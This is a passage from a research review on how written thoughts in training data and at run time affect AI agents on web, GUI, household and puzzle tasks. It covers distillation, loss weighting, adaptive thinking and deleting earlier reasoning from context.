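The researchers offer several explanations for the 17-point drop. One is that concise thoughts are easier to learn from, but the high-budget teacher's visible thoughts were no longer than the others. Another is that extended thinking leads the teacher into mistakes. Gemini succeeded more often with the reduced budget on all six sites, completing 80.8% of shopping tasks, for example, compared with 68.8% at its default setting. But the judge removed failed runs before training, and the default setting still supplied 15,351 training steps, only 6% fewer. In a separate experiment,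 a student trained on 9,999 steps from the reduced-budget teacher reached 40.2%, so a modest shortage of successful runs cannot explain the drop.

Their third explanation seems more promising. With a larger budget, Gemini may do more of its reasoning internally and write only a summary where the student can see it. The thoughts would be legible, but the student would have to imitate actions that depend partly on reasoning missing from both the thoughts and the context.

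Missing reasoning cannot fully explain this result, though, because the student with no thoughts at all scored 33.6%. As with the shortened thoughts, a partial account of the reasoning seems to have been worse than none. The high-budget teacher's actions may also have been harder to imitate. Training a student on the high-budget trajectories with the thoughts deleted would help distinguish these explanations. A score near 34% would suggest that the thoughts were the problem, and a score near 24% would suggest that the actions were.

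### Thinking, plans and memory notes

Ishmam and Marino (2026) compared different kinds of thought in *TIMEWARP*. Their benchmark has an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs modelled mostly on different periods of web history. GPT-5 produced the training trajectories. At each step it wrote some thinking, a plan and a memory note, and then an action. The first three don't affect the website, so they all count as thoughts in the sense used here.

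GPT-5 wrote this text before acting, but it already had the correct answer and a human-refined plan. With this help it succeeded on 757 of 768 training tasks, so the outcome filter discarded almost nothing. Its thoughts resemble the rationales that STaR's model wrote from a hint, except that GPT-5's hint covered a whole task and it still had to find each action.

Ishmam and Marino trained Qwen-3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on all eight combinations of the three kinds of text. The table gives success rates on one of the six designs, as percentages averaged over three runs.

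| Text kept alongside the actions | All tasks | Tasks spanning several sites |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3 | 21.7 |
| Thinking | 25.9 | 40.6 |
| Memory | 25.2 | 36.2 |
| Plan | 29.5 | 34.8 |
| Thinking and memory | 30.7 | 36.2 |
| Thinking and plan | 32.4 | 50.7 |
| Memory and plan | 35.9 | 47.8 |
| All three | 38.5 | 49.3 |

Because every combination was tested, the effect of each kind of text can be averaged over the four settings of the other two. Plans add 7.8 points on average, memory notes 4.8 and thinking 3.4. Each kind helps in all four settings. The test set has only 103 goals, so the average effect of thinking is three or four goals per run. The ranking of the three is therefore less certain than the overall gain.

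Much of the benefit of written thoughts probably comes from how these agents handle history. To save space, an agent sees the current page and its own earlier responses, but not the earlier pages. When it leaves an encyclopedia article for the shop, it loses anything from the article that it didn't write down. An agent that writes only actions can therefore keep almost nothing. On tasks spanning several sites, adding any one kind of text raised the success rate by at least 13 points, even when the text was labelled as thinking and not as memory. On news tasks, where there is less to carry between sites, the rate rose only from 42.4% with actions alone to 47.0% with all the kinds of text. Removing thoughts might hurt an agent much less if it could still see its earlier pages.

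In their main experiment, they train and test three models on all six designs. All the agents read a text description of each page. The figures are again success rates in percent.

| Model | Untrained | Actions only | Actions and thinking | All text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 20.4 | 18.5 | 27.4 | 37.7 |
| Qwen-3 4B Thinking | 28.8 | 12.6 | 23.7 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 23.6 | 27.0 |

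Training on actions alone left every model below its untrained score. The drop was largest for Qwen-3 4B Thinking, which already reasons at length before it answers. Even when trained on all of GPT-5's text, it scored slightly below its untrained score. Ishmam and Marino suggest the cause is a mismatch between GPT-5's way of reasoning and the model's own.

The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, because the main experiment and the eight-way comparison give different scores for Qwen-3 4B on the same design. Adding thinking to actions raises the score from 16.5% to 32.7% in the main experiment, a gain of 16.2 points, but from 23.3% to 25.9% in the eight-way comparison, a gain of 2.6 points. The score with all the text is 38.5% in both, so some difference in the set-up presumably affected the other students.

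The second concern is that Ishmam and Marino tested their agents with reasoning, planning and memory switched on. If this applied to the students trained only on actions, they had to respond in a format they had not been trained on. Llama's score of 0.3% looks more like a failure to handle that format than a measure of how well a model can act without thinking.

### Thoughts during reinforcement learning

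*ML-Agent* (Liu, Chai et al., 2025) comes closer to self-training. Its agent does machine-learning engineering. It edits a program that trains a model, runs the program, and tries to improve the result. Before each action, it reflects on the last observation, updates a research plan, checks which facts it has confirmed, and explains what it will do next.

Liu, Chai and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 trajectories, covering nine tasks, in which GPT-4o-mini wrote thoughts before its actions. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning, starting it from situations in GPT-4o-mini's trajectories and having it write the next step itself. The reward was −1 for an invalid action or an error, 0 for a valid action that did not edit the program, and proportional to the change in the task's score for a successful edit. In this stage the model learned from its own thoughts and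 actions, though it had first learned to write thoughts from GPT-4o-mini.

The comparison agent was trained to write only actions, with matching data in the supervised stage. Performance was measured as the average percentage improvement over the starting program across eight runs per task. The paper's text mentions 13 tasks, but its table lists 12. The agent with thoughts did better on all 12, with an average improvement of 11.7%, compared with 5.4% for the agent without them.

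Two tasks account for about three fifths of the total difference. The improvement rose from 13.0% to 33.8% on CIFAR-10, which involves classifying small images, and from 28.7% to 52.4% on cleaning up scanned documents. Some of the other differences are tiny, such as 0.00% against 0.01% for detecting toxic comments. If each task were a coin toss, a given agent would win all 12 only once in 4,096 tries, so chance variation between tasks is unlikely to explain the direction of the result. But the comparison has only one trained agent of each kind, and a lucky training run could raise an agent's results on every task at once.

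Much of the deleted text served as memory. The research plan records confirmed results, and the agent has to carry it from one step to the next, so deleting it removes a running log of the project. But the agent without thoughts could still do some reasoning inside its actions. To edit a program, it writes a detailed instruction in ordinary language, and another model makes the change. An instruction such as "add dropout, since the model is overfitting" includes a reason. This may have reduced the harm from deleting the thoughts, and the same deletion might do more damage to an agent whose actions are only clicks.

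The experiment also doesn't show at which stage the thoughts helped. They may have made GPT-4o-mini's behaviour easier to imitate, or given the student more varied ideas to try during reinforcement learning. STaR is still the nearest comparison in which the model wrote all its own reasoning, but it involves single questions with no sequence of actions.

### An agent that did well without thoughts

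Agents can score high in some environments without thoughts. LM-BUTLER is a GPT-2 model that Micheli and Fleuret fine-tuned in 2021 to play ALFWorld using actions alone. It solved 96% of the tasks, the same share as the best single agent from A3T, which learned from thoughts that GPT-3.5 and the agent itself wrote.

Yao and colleagues compare ReAct's 71% success rate on ALFWorld with the 37% of BUTLER, an older imitation-learning agent. They mention LM-BUTLER in a footnote but leave it out of the comparison because it was trained on all types of task together. Their claim that ReAct outperforms imitation learning on ALFWorld therefore does not cover the strongest imitation learner available at the time.

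LM-BUTLER trained on all 3,553 of ALFWorld's training tasks, while A3T used 600. One interpretation is that thoughts reduce the amount of training data an agent needs. ALFWorld has six types of task, and its houses and commands resemble one another, so a model with enough demonstrations can learn which action usually follows which situation without writing out why. A model with fewer demonstrations may gain more from a written thought such as "lamps are usually on desks", because the thought also applies to rooms the model has not seen.

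The two agents differ in too many other ways to confirm this. A3T used Mistral-7B, a much larger and newer model that probably knew more about household objects before fine-tuning. It also attempted failed tasks repeatedly, which could yield several successful trajectories per task, so the number of tasks understates how much data it had. LM-BUTLER does show that training on actions alone can work very well. The near-zero score of Ishmam and Marino's Llama agent must therefore have a more specific cause than the lack of thoughts in its training data.

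### What else changes when the thoughts are deleted

A student trained without thoughts normally also acts without them, so the 7.9-point gap in Lù and Reddy's experiment could come from thoughts serving as a training signal, or as computation or memory while the student acts.

Deleting thoughts also leaves the student with less text to learn from. In Lù and Reddy's data, reasoning makes up more than half of the 1,920 characters in an average response. A student trained without thoughts gets the same pages and the same number of examples, but each example trains it on far fewer tokens. Some of the benefit of thoughts might come from this additional relevant text, whether or not it explains the action.

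Many current models reason before they respond, and fine-tuning them on actions alone teaches them to stop. This probably explains part of Qwen-3 4B Thinking's fall from 28.8% to 12.6%. It may also have affected Lù and Reddy's student trained without thoughts, which beat the untrained model by only 2.6 points. That student may have learned a good deal about using websites but lost most of the benefit because it stopped reasoning. If so, part of the apparent benefit of training on Gemini's thoughts is that the student keeps reasoning.

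### A two-by-two design

Researchers need to vary thoughts in training and thoughts at run time independently to separate their effects. This gives four success rates, one for each combination of training and running the agent with or without thoughts.

| | Acts directly | Writes a thought before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without thoughts | S₀₀ | S₀₁ |
| Trained with thoughts | S₁₀ | S₁₁ |

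The usual experiment measures only S₁₁ − S₀₀. With S₁₀ as well, the difference splits into two parts:

S₁₁ − S₀₀ = (S₁₀ − S₀₀) + (S₁₁ − S₁₀)

The first part measures the effect of thoughts in the training data on an agent that acts directly. The second measures the effect of writing thoughts at run time on an agent that learned from them. S₀₁ shows whether an agent trained only on actions can still make use of thinking. In all the invented figures below, the gap between S₁₁ and S₀₀ is 8 points.

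| Case | S₀₀ | S₁₀ | S₀₁ | S₁₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 41 | 35 | 42 |
| B | 34 | 35 | 41 | 42 |
| C | 34 | 30 | 30 | 42 |

In case A, training on thoughts puts nearly all the benefit in the weights, so a developer could then save time and money by having the agent act directly. In case B, the thoughts in the data add almost nothing, so the developer could train on actions and let the model think in its own way at run time. In case C, thoughts help only if the agent both learns from them and writes them. The interaction S₁₁ − S₁₀ − S₀₁ + S₀₀, which measures this dependence, is 0 in cases A and B and 16 in case C.

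The two mixed cells are hard to measure fairly. An agent that has always written thoughts first may perform poorly when it has to act directly, and so may an agent trained only on actions when a prompt asks it to think. Ishmam and Marino's action-only students may belong in the S₀₁ cell for this reason, and the gap they report would then be S₁₁ − S₀₁. Case C could also arise from unfamiliar formats alone, so a large interaction would not prove that the agent depends on the content of its thoughts. Giving every student some practice in both formats would reduce this problem.

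The design does not control for the amount of training text or for displaced habits. Testing the untrained model in both run-time modes would show what each kind of training added or took away. Researchers could also give the thought-free student more trajectories until the token counts match. Filling the gap with irrelevant thoughts would be a worse control. WebClipper's results suggest that ill-fitting thoughts harm the student, which would make the real thoughts look better than they are.

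Applying the design to self-training also requires thoughts that the student wrote itself. Lù and Reddy propose keeping Gemini's correct actions and replacing its reasoning with the student's own, but they have not yet tried this. Training students on the same actions with Gemini's thoughts, their own thoughts or no thoughts would show how much of the 7.9 points depends on a stronger model writing the reasoning.

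## Training on a mix of reasoned and direct actions

A developer can also train an agent on a mix of examples with and without thoughts. This option matters most for agents that operate a graphical user interface (GUI), meaning the windows, buttons and menus of a computer or phone. Thoughts seem to help with one part of these agents' work and interfere with another.

Suppose an agent has to switch off the 7:00 alarm on a phone. It first decides what to do next, such as open the clock app, scroll or tap a switch. If it decides to tap, it then has to give the coordinates, as in click(912, 448). Researchers call this second step grounding, which means finding the exact screen element or coordinates an action should target. The thought "the 7:00 alarm is still on, so I should tap its switch" can settle the decision, but the model still has to find the switch's position in the screenshot.

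Recent tests show both effects. In *CUA-Skill* (2026), success on Windows tasks rose from 33.3% to 50.3% when GPT-5, which planned the steps, used its low reasoning setting instead of its minimal one. *CUA-Lite* (2026), a platform for training and testing computer-use agents, compared Qwen models with reasoning on and off, and reasoning lowered every model's average grounding score. The effect varied on other tests, with Qwen3.8-27B gaining 15 points on mobile tasks and losing 6.3 on desktop tasks. GPT models benefited from reasoning far more than Qwen models, so whether reasoning hurts performance may depend on how developers train a model.

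One way to avoid the problem is to divide the work between two models. *ScaleCUA* (2025) describes a model that can find coordinates for a separate planner such as GPT-4o. Most of the studies below try to keep both planning and finding coordinates in one model.

### Longer responses and missed targets

Yang, Wu and colleagues (*GUI-Libra*, 2026) studied the conflict in the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. They started from public recordings of phone and website use. A separate model saw each recorded action and wrote a thought to precede it, averaging 210 tokens. The thoughts are therefore distilled and mostly post-hoc, although that model could choose a different action if it had good reason to. They then dropped steps where another model rarely reproduced the recorded action and steps whose coordinates missed the element named by the thought-writing model, leaving 81,000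 steps. These checks cover the action and its target, but not whether the thought is a sound reason for the action.

Their first experiment used ScreenSpot-v2, a test of locating elements in screenshots. They prompted the models to reason first and grouped the responses by length. Accuracy fell as responses got longer, both before and after fine-tuning on thoughts. Fine-tuning also produced many more responses of over 250 tokens, where accuracy was especially poor.

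This finding is only a correlation. A cluttered screen could both lengthen the response and make the target harder to find. Comparing long and short responses to the same screenshot would control for clutter.

The second experiment changed the training data for the 3-billion-parameter model. Training it only to turn a description of an element into coordinates improved grounding slightly. Training it on actions without thoughts made grounding slightly worse, and training it on both thoughts and actions made it much worse. This is better evidence that the thoughts caused the harm. Yang and colleagues blame the thoughts' excessive length, but the experiment compared long thoughts only with none, so confirming this would require a model trained on short thoughts. The model trained on thoughts also wrote them during the test, so the harm may have come from writing them then rather than from changes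 to its weights.

### Two copies of each example and a weighted loss

Yang and colleagues call their remedy action-aware supervised fine-tuning. Every example appears in the training data twice, once with the thought before the action and once without it. At run time, the prompt determines which format the model uses.

They also change the loss so that tokens in the action count for more than tokens in the thought. Let c be the context and h the thought, as before. Let g be the coordinates and a the rest of the action, such as its type and any text to enter. Vertical bars around a letter give its number of tokens. The loss for one example is

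−[log p(h | c) + α_a log p(a | c, h) + α_g log p(g | c, h, a)] / (|h| + α_a |a| + α_g |g|)

By default, α_a is 2 and α_g is 4. The denominator is the total weight of all tokens, so raising the weights redistributes the loss instead of making it larger overall. In the direct copies, h is empty and the first term disappears.

Suppose a response has 210 thought tokens, 20 action tokens and 10 coordinate tokens.

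| Part | Tokens | Share with equal weights | Weight | Tokens × weight | Share with new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought | 210 | 87.5% | 1 | 210 | 72.4% |
| Action | 20 | 8.3% | 2 | 40 | 13.8% |
| Coordinates | 10 | 4.2% | 4 | 40 | 13.8% |

The coordinates' share rises from 4.2% to 13.8%, a factor of 3.3 rather than 4, because the total also grows, from 240 to 290. The thought still accounts for almost three quarters of the loss.

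In the direct copy of this example, the coordinates account for a third of the loss with equal weights and half with the new ones. Deleting the thought therefore raises their share of the loss more than changing the weights does. The actions in GUI-Libra are usually longer than 30 tokens, so the real shares are less lopsided, but the direct copies should still have a larger effect than the weights.

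Setting both weights to 1 gives ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues say that very large, equal weights approximate training without thoughts. This is true of which tokens the loss emphasises, but the model still learns to predict the action with the thought in its context. Only the direct copies train it to act without a thought. Liu, Wang and colleagues instead reduce the emphasis on actions by removing the action term from some of their examples.

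### Grounding in each mode

The table gives accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 in percent. Each row adds one change to the row above.

| Training | 3B, direct | 3B, reasoned | 7B, direct | 7B, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts in every example | – | 73.4 | – | 79.0 |
| Direct copies added | 79.4 | 73.8 | 85.6 | 81.4 |
| Weighted loss added | 81.0 | 76.2 | 86.8 | 83.4 |
| Reinforcement learning added | 83.2 | 83.4 | 88.5 | 89.3 |

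Each row compares the two modes using the same model and screenshots, so the difficulty of the screens can't explain the gap. After training on the mixture, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 5.6 points lower when asked to reason than when asked to act directly. Adding direct copies had hardly changed its accuracy in reasoned mode, so at this size they affected grounding mainly by providing a second mode that found targets better. The weighted loss raised accuracy in both modes at both sizes, by 1.2 to 2.4 points.

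Reinforcement learning then closed the gap. Here the model writes its own thoughts and actions for single recorded steps, and the reward depends mainly on whether the action matches the recorded one, including whether a click lands inside the target. The 3-billion-parameter model's reasoned responses stayed about 200 tokens long, yet their accuracy rose by 7.2 points, so long thoughts don't have to make clicks less accurate. The 7-billion-parameter model's result is harder to interpret because its direct responses grew from 76 to 124 tokens on average, and it may sometimes have reasoned without being prompted to.

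Additional training on grounding can also weaken planning. When Yang and colleagues added 20,000 pure grounding examples to the reinforcement learning of two newer Qwen models, grounding improved by 2 to 7 points, but most scores for choosing the next step fell. One model's accuracy on recorded website steps dropped from 49.1% to 43.9%.

### Whole tasks with and without thoughts

Yang and colleagues also ran the 3-billion-parameter model on AndroidWorld, where an agent carries out tasks on a simulated phone. Their results fill three of the four cells in the two-by-two design from the previous section. The table gives success rates in percent.

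| Cell | Training data | At run time | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₀₀ | Actions only | Acts directly | 5.2 | 12.2 |
| S₁₀ | Mixture | Acts directly | 8.7 | 18.3 |
| S₁₁ | Mixture | Writes thoughts | 13.0 | 25.2 |

After reinforcement learning, the full gap is 13.0 points. Training on thoughts accounts for 6.1 of them, even when the agent acts directly, and writing thoughts at run time accounts for the other 6.9. The comparison omits the fourth combination, an agent trained on actions alone and then asked to think.

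The percentages are consistent with a test of 115 tasks, which would make the two parts of the gap only seven and eight tasks. Chance is unlikely to explain the full gap, but the even split is uncertain. The mixture gave the agent practice at acting both with and without a written thought, which makes the comparison fairer. But reinforcement learning rewarded responses with a thought, so the agent may have been out of practice at acting directly by the end.

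The benefit of writing thoughts at run time probably comes mostly from computation, not memory. GUI-Libra's history includes short descriptions of earlier actions but omits the thoughts, so a thought can affect later steps only through the action it leads to and that action's description.

Tests of single steps gave different results. On recorded website steps, the supervised model chose the recorded action 37.1% of the time when acting directly and 32.0% when reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the two modes scored almost the same. These tests count an action as wrong if it differs from the recording, even if it would also have worked. They also don't require the agent to recover from its own mistakes, which may be where thoughts help most. A developer who looked only at these scores might remove thoughts that the agent needs for whole tasks.

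Most of the online gain during supervised fine-tuning came with the direct copies. Success in reasoned mode was 5.2% with thoughts in every example, 11.3% with direct copies added and 13.0% with the weighted loss as well. The last increase amounts to two tasks and could easily be chance. All of these scores are low by current standards. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) report in *cua-speedrun* that computer-use agents have recently surpassed human performance on many standard benchmarks, and the balance between reasoned and direct actions may be different for those agents.

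### Short thoughts for clicks

*UI-AGILE* (Lian, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tried shortening thoughts instead of deleting them. Qwen2.5-VL models were trained with reinforcement learning on about 9,000 examples, writing their own thoughts before acting. On grounding examples, a method called Simple Thinking rewards thoughts of a suitable length. Thoughts of 120 to 200 characters, roughly one or two sentences, earn the full reward, which falls smoothly to zero at 50 and 300 characters. Finishing the sentence earns a small bonus. The model gets these rewards only if its click lands inside the target. On examples of other actions, thoughts can be any length.

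Lian and colleagues compared Simple Thinking, which uses short thoughts, with no thinking and with ordinary, unrestricted thinking in the 3-billion-parameter model. Grounding was best with no thoughts, slightly worse with short thoughts and worst with unrestricted ones. The model was about equally good at choosing and carrying out steps on a phone with short or unrestricted thoughts, and much worse with none. Training with unrestricted thinking also took about 1.7 times as long as training with Simple Thinking.

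This is better evidence about length than GUI-Libra's correlation because the researchers changed the length themselves. It doesn't isolate length completely, since the bonus for complete sentences also changed. The reward also doesn't measure whether a thought helped, so a model could earn it by writing two sentences of filler before a click it would have made anyway.

### Mixtures in UI-TARS and OpenCUA

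UI-TARS was trained on traces both with and without thoughts, so Qin and colleagues could switch its thinking on or off with a prompt. With one attempt per step, acting directly was slightly better on three benchmarks that resembled the training data, but thinking was clearly better on AndroidWorld, which did not resemble it. GUI-Libra shows much the same pattern.

*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) used three training formats: the action alone, the action with a thought, and the action with a thought and a description of the screen. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the thoughts and descriptions after seeing the human action, with a red mark and an enlarged image showing where the person had clicked. Wang and colleagues wanted the model to learn different links from each format. The longest format connects the screen to the thought, but it may also describe irrelevant elements. The middle format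 connects the thought to the action, and the shortest focuses on the action.

At run time, OpenCUA uses the middle format for the current step and the short one for its record of previous steps. The short training examples therefore also resemble the history the agent will receive, which is a practical reason for mixing formats that is largely unrelated to clicking.

Training on about 27,000 trajectories of screens and actions alone gave 4.4% success on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. The full recipe reached 18.5% with a similar number of trajectories. It also changed other things, such as how the agent sees its history, so the comparison doesn't show how much the thoughts or the mixture contributed.

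### What the mixture changes

The clearest result of mixing is a model that can work in two modes. GUI-Libra's direct mode is better at finding targets after supervised fine-tuning, while its reasoned mode completes more tasks. Adding the direct copies also raised the reasoned mode's score on AndroidWorld from 5.2% to 11.3%, which switching modes can't explain.

Yang and colleagues trained the model for one pass on the doubled dataset and two passes on the ordinary one, so it saw each recorded action twice either way. With the mixture, it saw each thought once instead of twice, and the actions made up a larger share of the loss in the direct copies. The improvement could come from that larger share, from less repetition of another model's thoughts, or from practice at acting straight from the screen. Training with a weighted loss but no direct copies would help separate these explanations.

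Mixing could also make the action depend less on the thought. Both copies of an example have the same correct action, so the model can fit both by learning to ignore the thought and choose the action from the screen and the task. In the alarm example, such an agent would still tap the 7:00 switch after writing that it should tap the one for 8:00. This would protect its actions from mistakes in its reasoning but make the reasoning a poor guide to what it will do.

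GUI-Libra's results don't show whether this happened. Writing thoughts still changed the success rate after training on the mixture, so the thoughts had not become irrelevant. Researchers could settle the question by swapping in different thoughts, both for an agent trained on the mixture and for one trained only on reasoned actions.

### Learning when to think

In GUI-Libra, the prompt determines whether the agent thinks. Every training example appears both with and without a thought, so the data doesn't show which steps need one. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, suggests that agents could learn for themselves when to think. Some screen agents already do something similar, such as AdaGUI-R1, which cut unnecessary reasoning tokens by 40% according to another survey, *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026).

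Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, developed a method called RACE that looks for thoughts an agent could have done without:

1. Take a trajectory with a thought at every step, and calculate the average log-probability per token of each recorded action.
2. Starting at the second step, delete the thought and recalculate this figure for the current action and all later ones.
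3. If no figure falls by more than a fixed tolerance, leave the thought out. Otherwise, put it back. Then go on to the next step.

In the household task, the thought "Paper 2 is here, so I should take it" would probably be deleted, because the first thought and the observation already make "take paper 2" very probable. One weakness is that each test measures the loss from the log-probabilities left by the previous deletions, so small losses can add up. With a tolerance of 0.1, five deletions could together lower a later action's average log-probability by 0.5.

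Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on the shortened trajectories, then trained it with reinforcement learning on its own runs. In successful runs, they again identified unnecessary thoughts, stopped the reward from reinforcing them, and trained the model to end its thinking immediately at those steps. The table compares RACE with ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Steps without a thought, RACE | Success, RACE | Success, ordinary training | Reduction in reasoning tokens |
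|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 69.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% | 32% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 55.7% | 53.4% | 52.0% | 80% |
| AppWorld (tasks across apps) | 52.2% | 65.1% | 65.3% | 46% |
| DeepSearch (questions needing search) | 5.8% | 35.0% | 35.8% | 62% |

On the first three benchmarks, the agent skipped more than half its thoughts with little change in success. During reinforcement learning on ScienceWorld, the average length of its remaining thoughts rose from 132 to 273 tokens, which suggests that it reasoned mainly on harder steps. On DeepSearch, it still thought at nearly every step, but its thoughts were much shorter.

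These agents act through text commands and software calls, so they never have to find a point on a screen. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to leave out thoughts it doesn't need, but it can't show whether doing so makes clicks more accurate. For screen agents, researchers could calculate the same deletion test separately for the coordinate tokens to find steps where a thought makes the right action more likely but the right coordinates less likely.

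## Removing thoughts while the agent runs

Researchers can change what an agent writes or keeps in its context without changing its weights. One intervention stops the agent from writing a thought before its next action. Another lets it write new thoughts but deletes older ones from its context. With the unmodified agent, these would give three versions at step 3 of the household run, when the agent has the paper and needs a lamp.

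| Version | Thoughts from steps 1 and 2 | New thought at step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full thinking | In the context | Yes |
| Short memory | Deleted | Yes |
| Direct action | Never written | No |

An agent that never writes thoughts has none to remember, so comparing the first row with the last combines the effects of computation and memory. Comparing neighbouring rows separates them. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) measured both effects on state-tracking tasks of 8 and 16 turns. With an ordinary chat format, writing new reasoning had a large effect on Qwen3-8B's error rate, and retaining old reasoning had a smaller one. Qwen3-8B compensated for the deletions by writing about 8,300 characters of reasoning per turn, compared with about 3,600 when it kept its old thoughts. An agent can therefore lose useful notes and still score well by working the same things out again.

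### Acting without a new thought

Early tests found little benefit from thoughts. *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) repeated the ReAct experiments on ALFWorld with newer models, which learned the format from two worked examples in the prompt. A placebo condition replaced the thoughts in those examples with general encouragement to breathe deeply and work step by step. The table gives success rates in percent.

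| Model | Test tasks | Actions only | Ordinary thoughts | Placebo thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 134 | 34.3 | 27.6 | 30.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 134 | 44.0 | 50.7 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4 | 60 | 70.0 | 26.7 | 36.6 |
| Claude Opus | 60 | 43.3 | 56.6 | 30.0 |

The GPT models did about as well with placebo thoughts as with real ones, or at most ten points worse. GPT-4 did far better with no thoughts at all. Claude Opus, however, solved 16 fewer tasks with placebo thoughts than with real ones. That difference is unlikely to be chance, so the content of the thoughts seems to have mattered for that model.

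Bhambri and colleagues attribute most of the agents' success to the similarity between the worked examples and the test task. When both examples came from a different type of household task, GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 50.7% to 5.2%. A model that can copy most of its actions from a close example has little need for written thoughts. They also tested WebShop, but no model scored above 8% with any version of the prompt, so those results can't show much about thoughts.

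In *Visual Agent Bench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without thoughts, GPT-4o scored 1.5 points higher on phone tasks and 3.7 higher on correcting the styling of web pages, but 6.9 lower in Minecraft. Claude's scores changed by about two points at most. Even the Minecraft loss is only eight tasks out of 116, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction. Minecraft also had the longest runs, up to 100 rounds, and the agent kept its old text but not its old images, so its thoughts may have preserved descriptions of earlier scenes. But the phone agent also lost its old images, and it did no worse without thoughts.

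These models are now old, and they were following prompts. In later models, the effect of thinking differs more clearly by type of task. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that switching on thinking in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus improved perception and planning but lowered success at precise actions such as alignment and navigation. Screen agents have similar trouble with coordinates.

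In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) found a definite benefit on puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In their system, five "explorer" agents study the pairs and write summaries, and five "definer" agents use the summaries to write Python programs that implement the rule. All ten run on DeepSeek V3.2 with its built-in thinking switched off, but they can reason in a scratchpad, a tool that only records text.

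Removing the definers' scratchpad lowered the share of puzzles solved within two guesses from 57.50% to 51.75%, a loss of 23 puzzles out of 400. The 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from 2.5 to 9.0 points. The cost per puzzle fell by about a third, from $0.25 to $0.17. Some written reasoning remained, because the explorers kept their scratchpads and the tool for submitting a program has its own field for reasoning. Removing every thought might well have lowered the share further.

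The definers lost both new thoughts and the memory of old ones, so this ablation can't separate the two effects. A simpler comparison in the same paper comes closer to isolating the effect of new thoughts. Given a single response to solve a puzzle, the model succeeded 15.5% of the time when it answered immediately and 30.0% when it filled in a reasoning field first. Memory of earlier thoughts can't explain that gain, because there was only one response.

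Thinking probably helps more on the puzzles because the model has to derive their rules, which aren't in the context, whereas an ALFWorld agent can often find its next move in the latest observation or a worked example. The studies also used different models, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation.

### Keeping or deleting older thoughts

Old thoughts can take up much of the context and add to the cost of every later step, so developers have a practical reason to delete them. But several have found that doing so hurts performance. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes an ablation that strips the thoughts from earlier turns before each call to the model. It reports that keeping them works better, with especially large gains in web research and software engineering, but gives no figures. MiniMax attributes the difference to errors that accumulate when a model without its old thoughts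 has to reconstruct its constraints and partial conclusions at every turn.

In practice, however, MiniMax doesn't keep everything. In its tests on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, some searches would run out of room if everything were kept, so the program discards all of the model's earlier replies and all tool outputs once they fill 30% of the maximum context.

*DeepTool* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve mathematics problems by alternating thoughts with Python code. A separate reasoning model wrote the thoughts that precede the code in the training data, following instructions from a planner that could see a reference solution, so this is distillation. Keeping old thoughts between turns improved results on all seven benchmarks. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 30.0%. That is ten more correct attempts out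 of 240 (eight at each of 30 problems), which is weak evidence on its own, but the agreement across seven benchmarks is more convincing.

*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) likewise found gains of roughly 3% to 5% for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on tasks that require several rounds of function calls.

*Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Flash in four kinds of open-ended dialogue. Retaining the model's private reasoning between replies lowered average scores for social role-play, emotional support and persuading people to donate to charity, and helped only in bargaining.

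### An agent that scored higher after deletion

*When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for deleting thoughts. The agent, DeepSeek V4 Flash, carried out long office, coding, security and web tasks, and wrote new thoughts before each action. The researchers varied only which thoughts stayed in its history, and kept every action and tool output.

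Their selective method works as follows:

1. After each step, split the new thought into blocks at the blank lines.
2. Have a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, read the history and calculate how uncertain it is about each token in a block. For a token, this is the entropy −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v), summed over every possible next token v.
3. Average the entropy over the tokens in each block.
4. Replace the 80% of blocks with the lowest averages with a marker that says something was skipped. Later steps see only this shortened version.

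A block such as "Now I'll run the tests" would probably score low, because the second model could guess most of it from the context, and predictable text carries little information. Wang and colleagues prove that a block's total entropy limits how much information it can add, but their method ranks blocks by average entropy per token. A long, fairly predictable block can have a low average and still contain a lot of information. The proof also assumes the true probabilities, and Qwen3.5-9B only estimates them. Given these two gaps between the proof and the method, the method is best judged by its results.

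The table gives average reward, multiplied by 100, on 80 tasks, with 20 of each kind.

| Older thoughts | Code | Office | Security | Web | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kept | 69.1 | 78.9 | 44.2 | 58.5 | 62.7 |
| All deleted | 69.2 | 82.0 | 67.4 | 68.5 | 71.8 |
| Selective deletion | 63.9 | 81.1 | 72.0 | 78.0 | 73.8 |
| Random 5% of tokens deleted | 59.8 | 81.1 | 64.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 |

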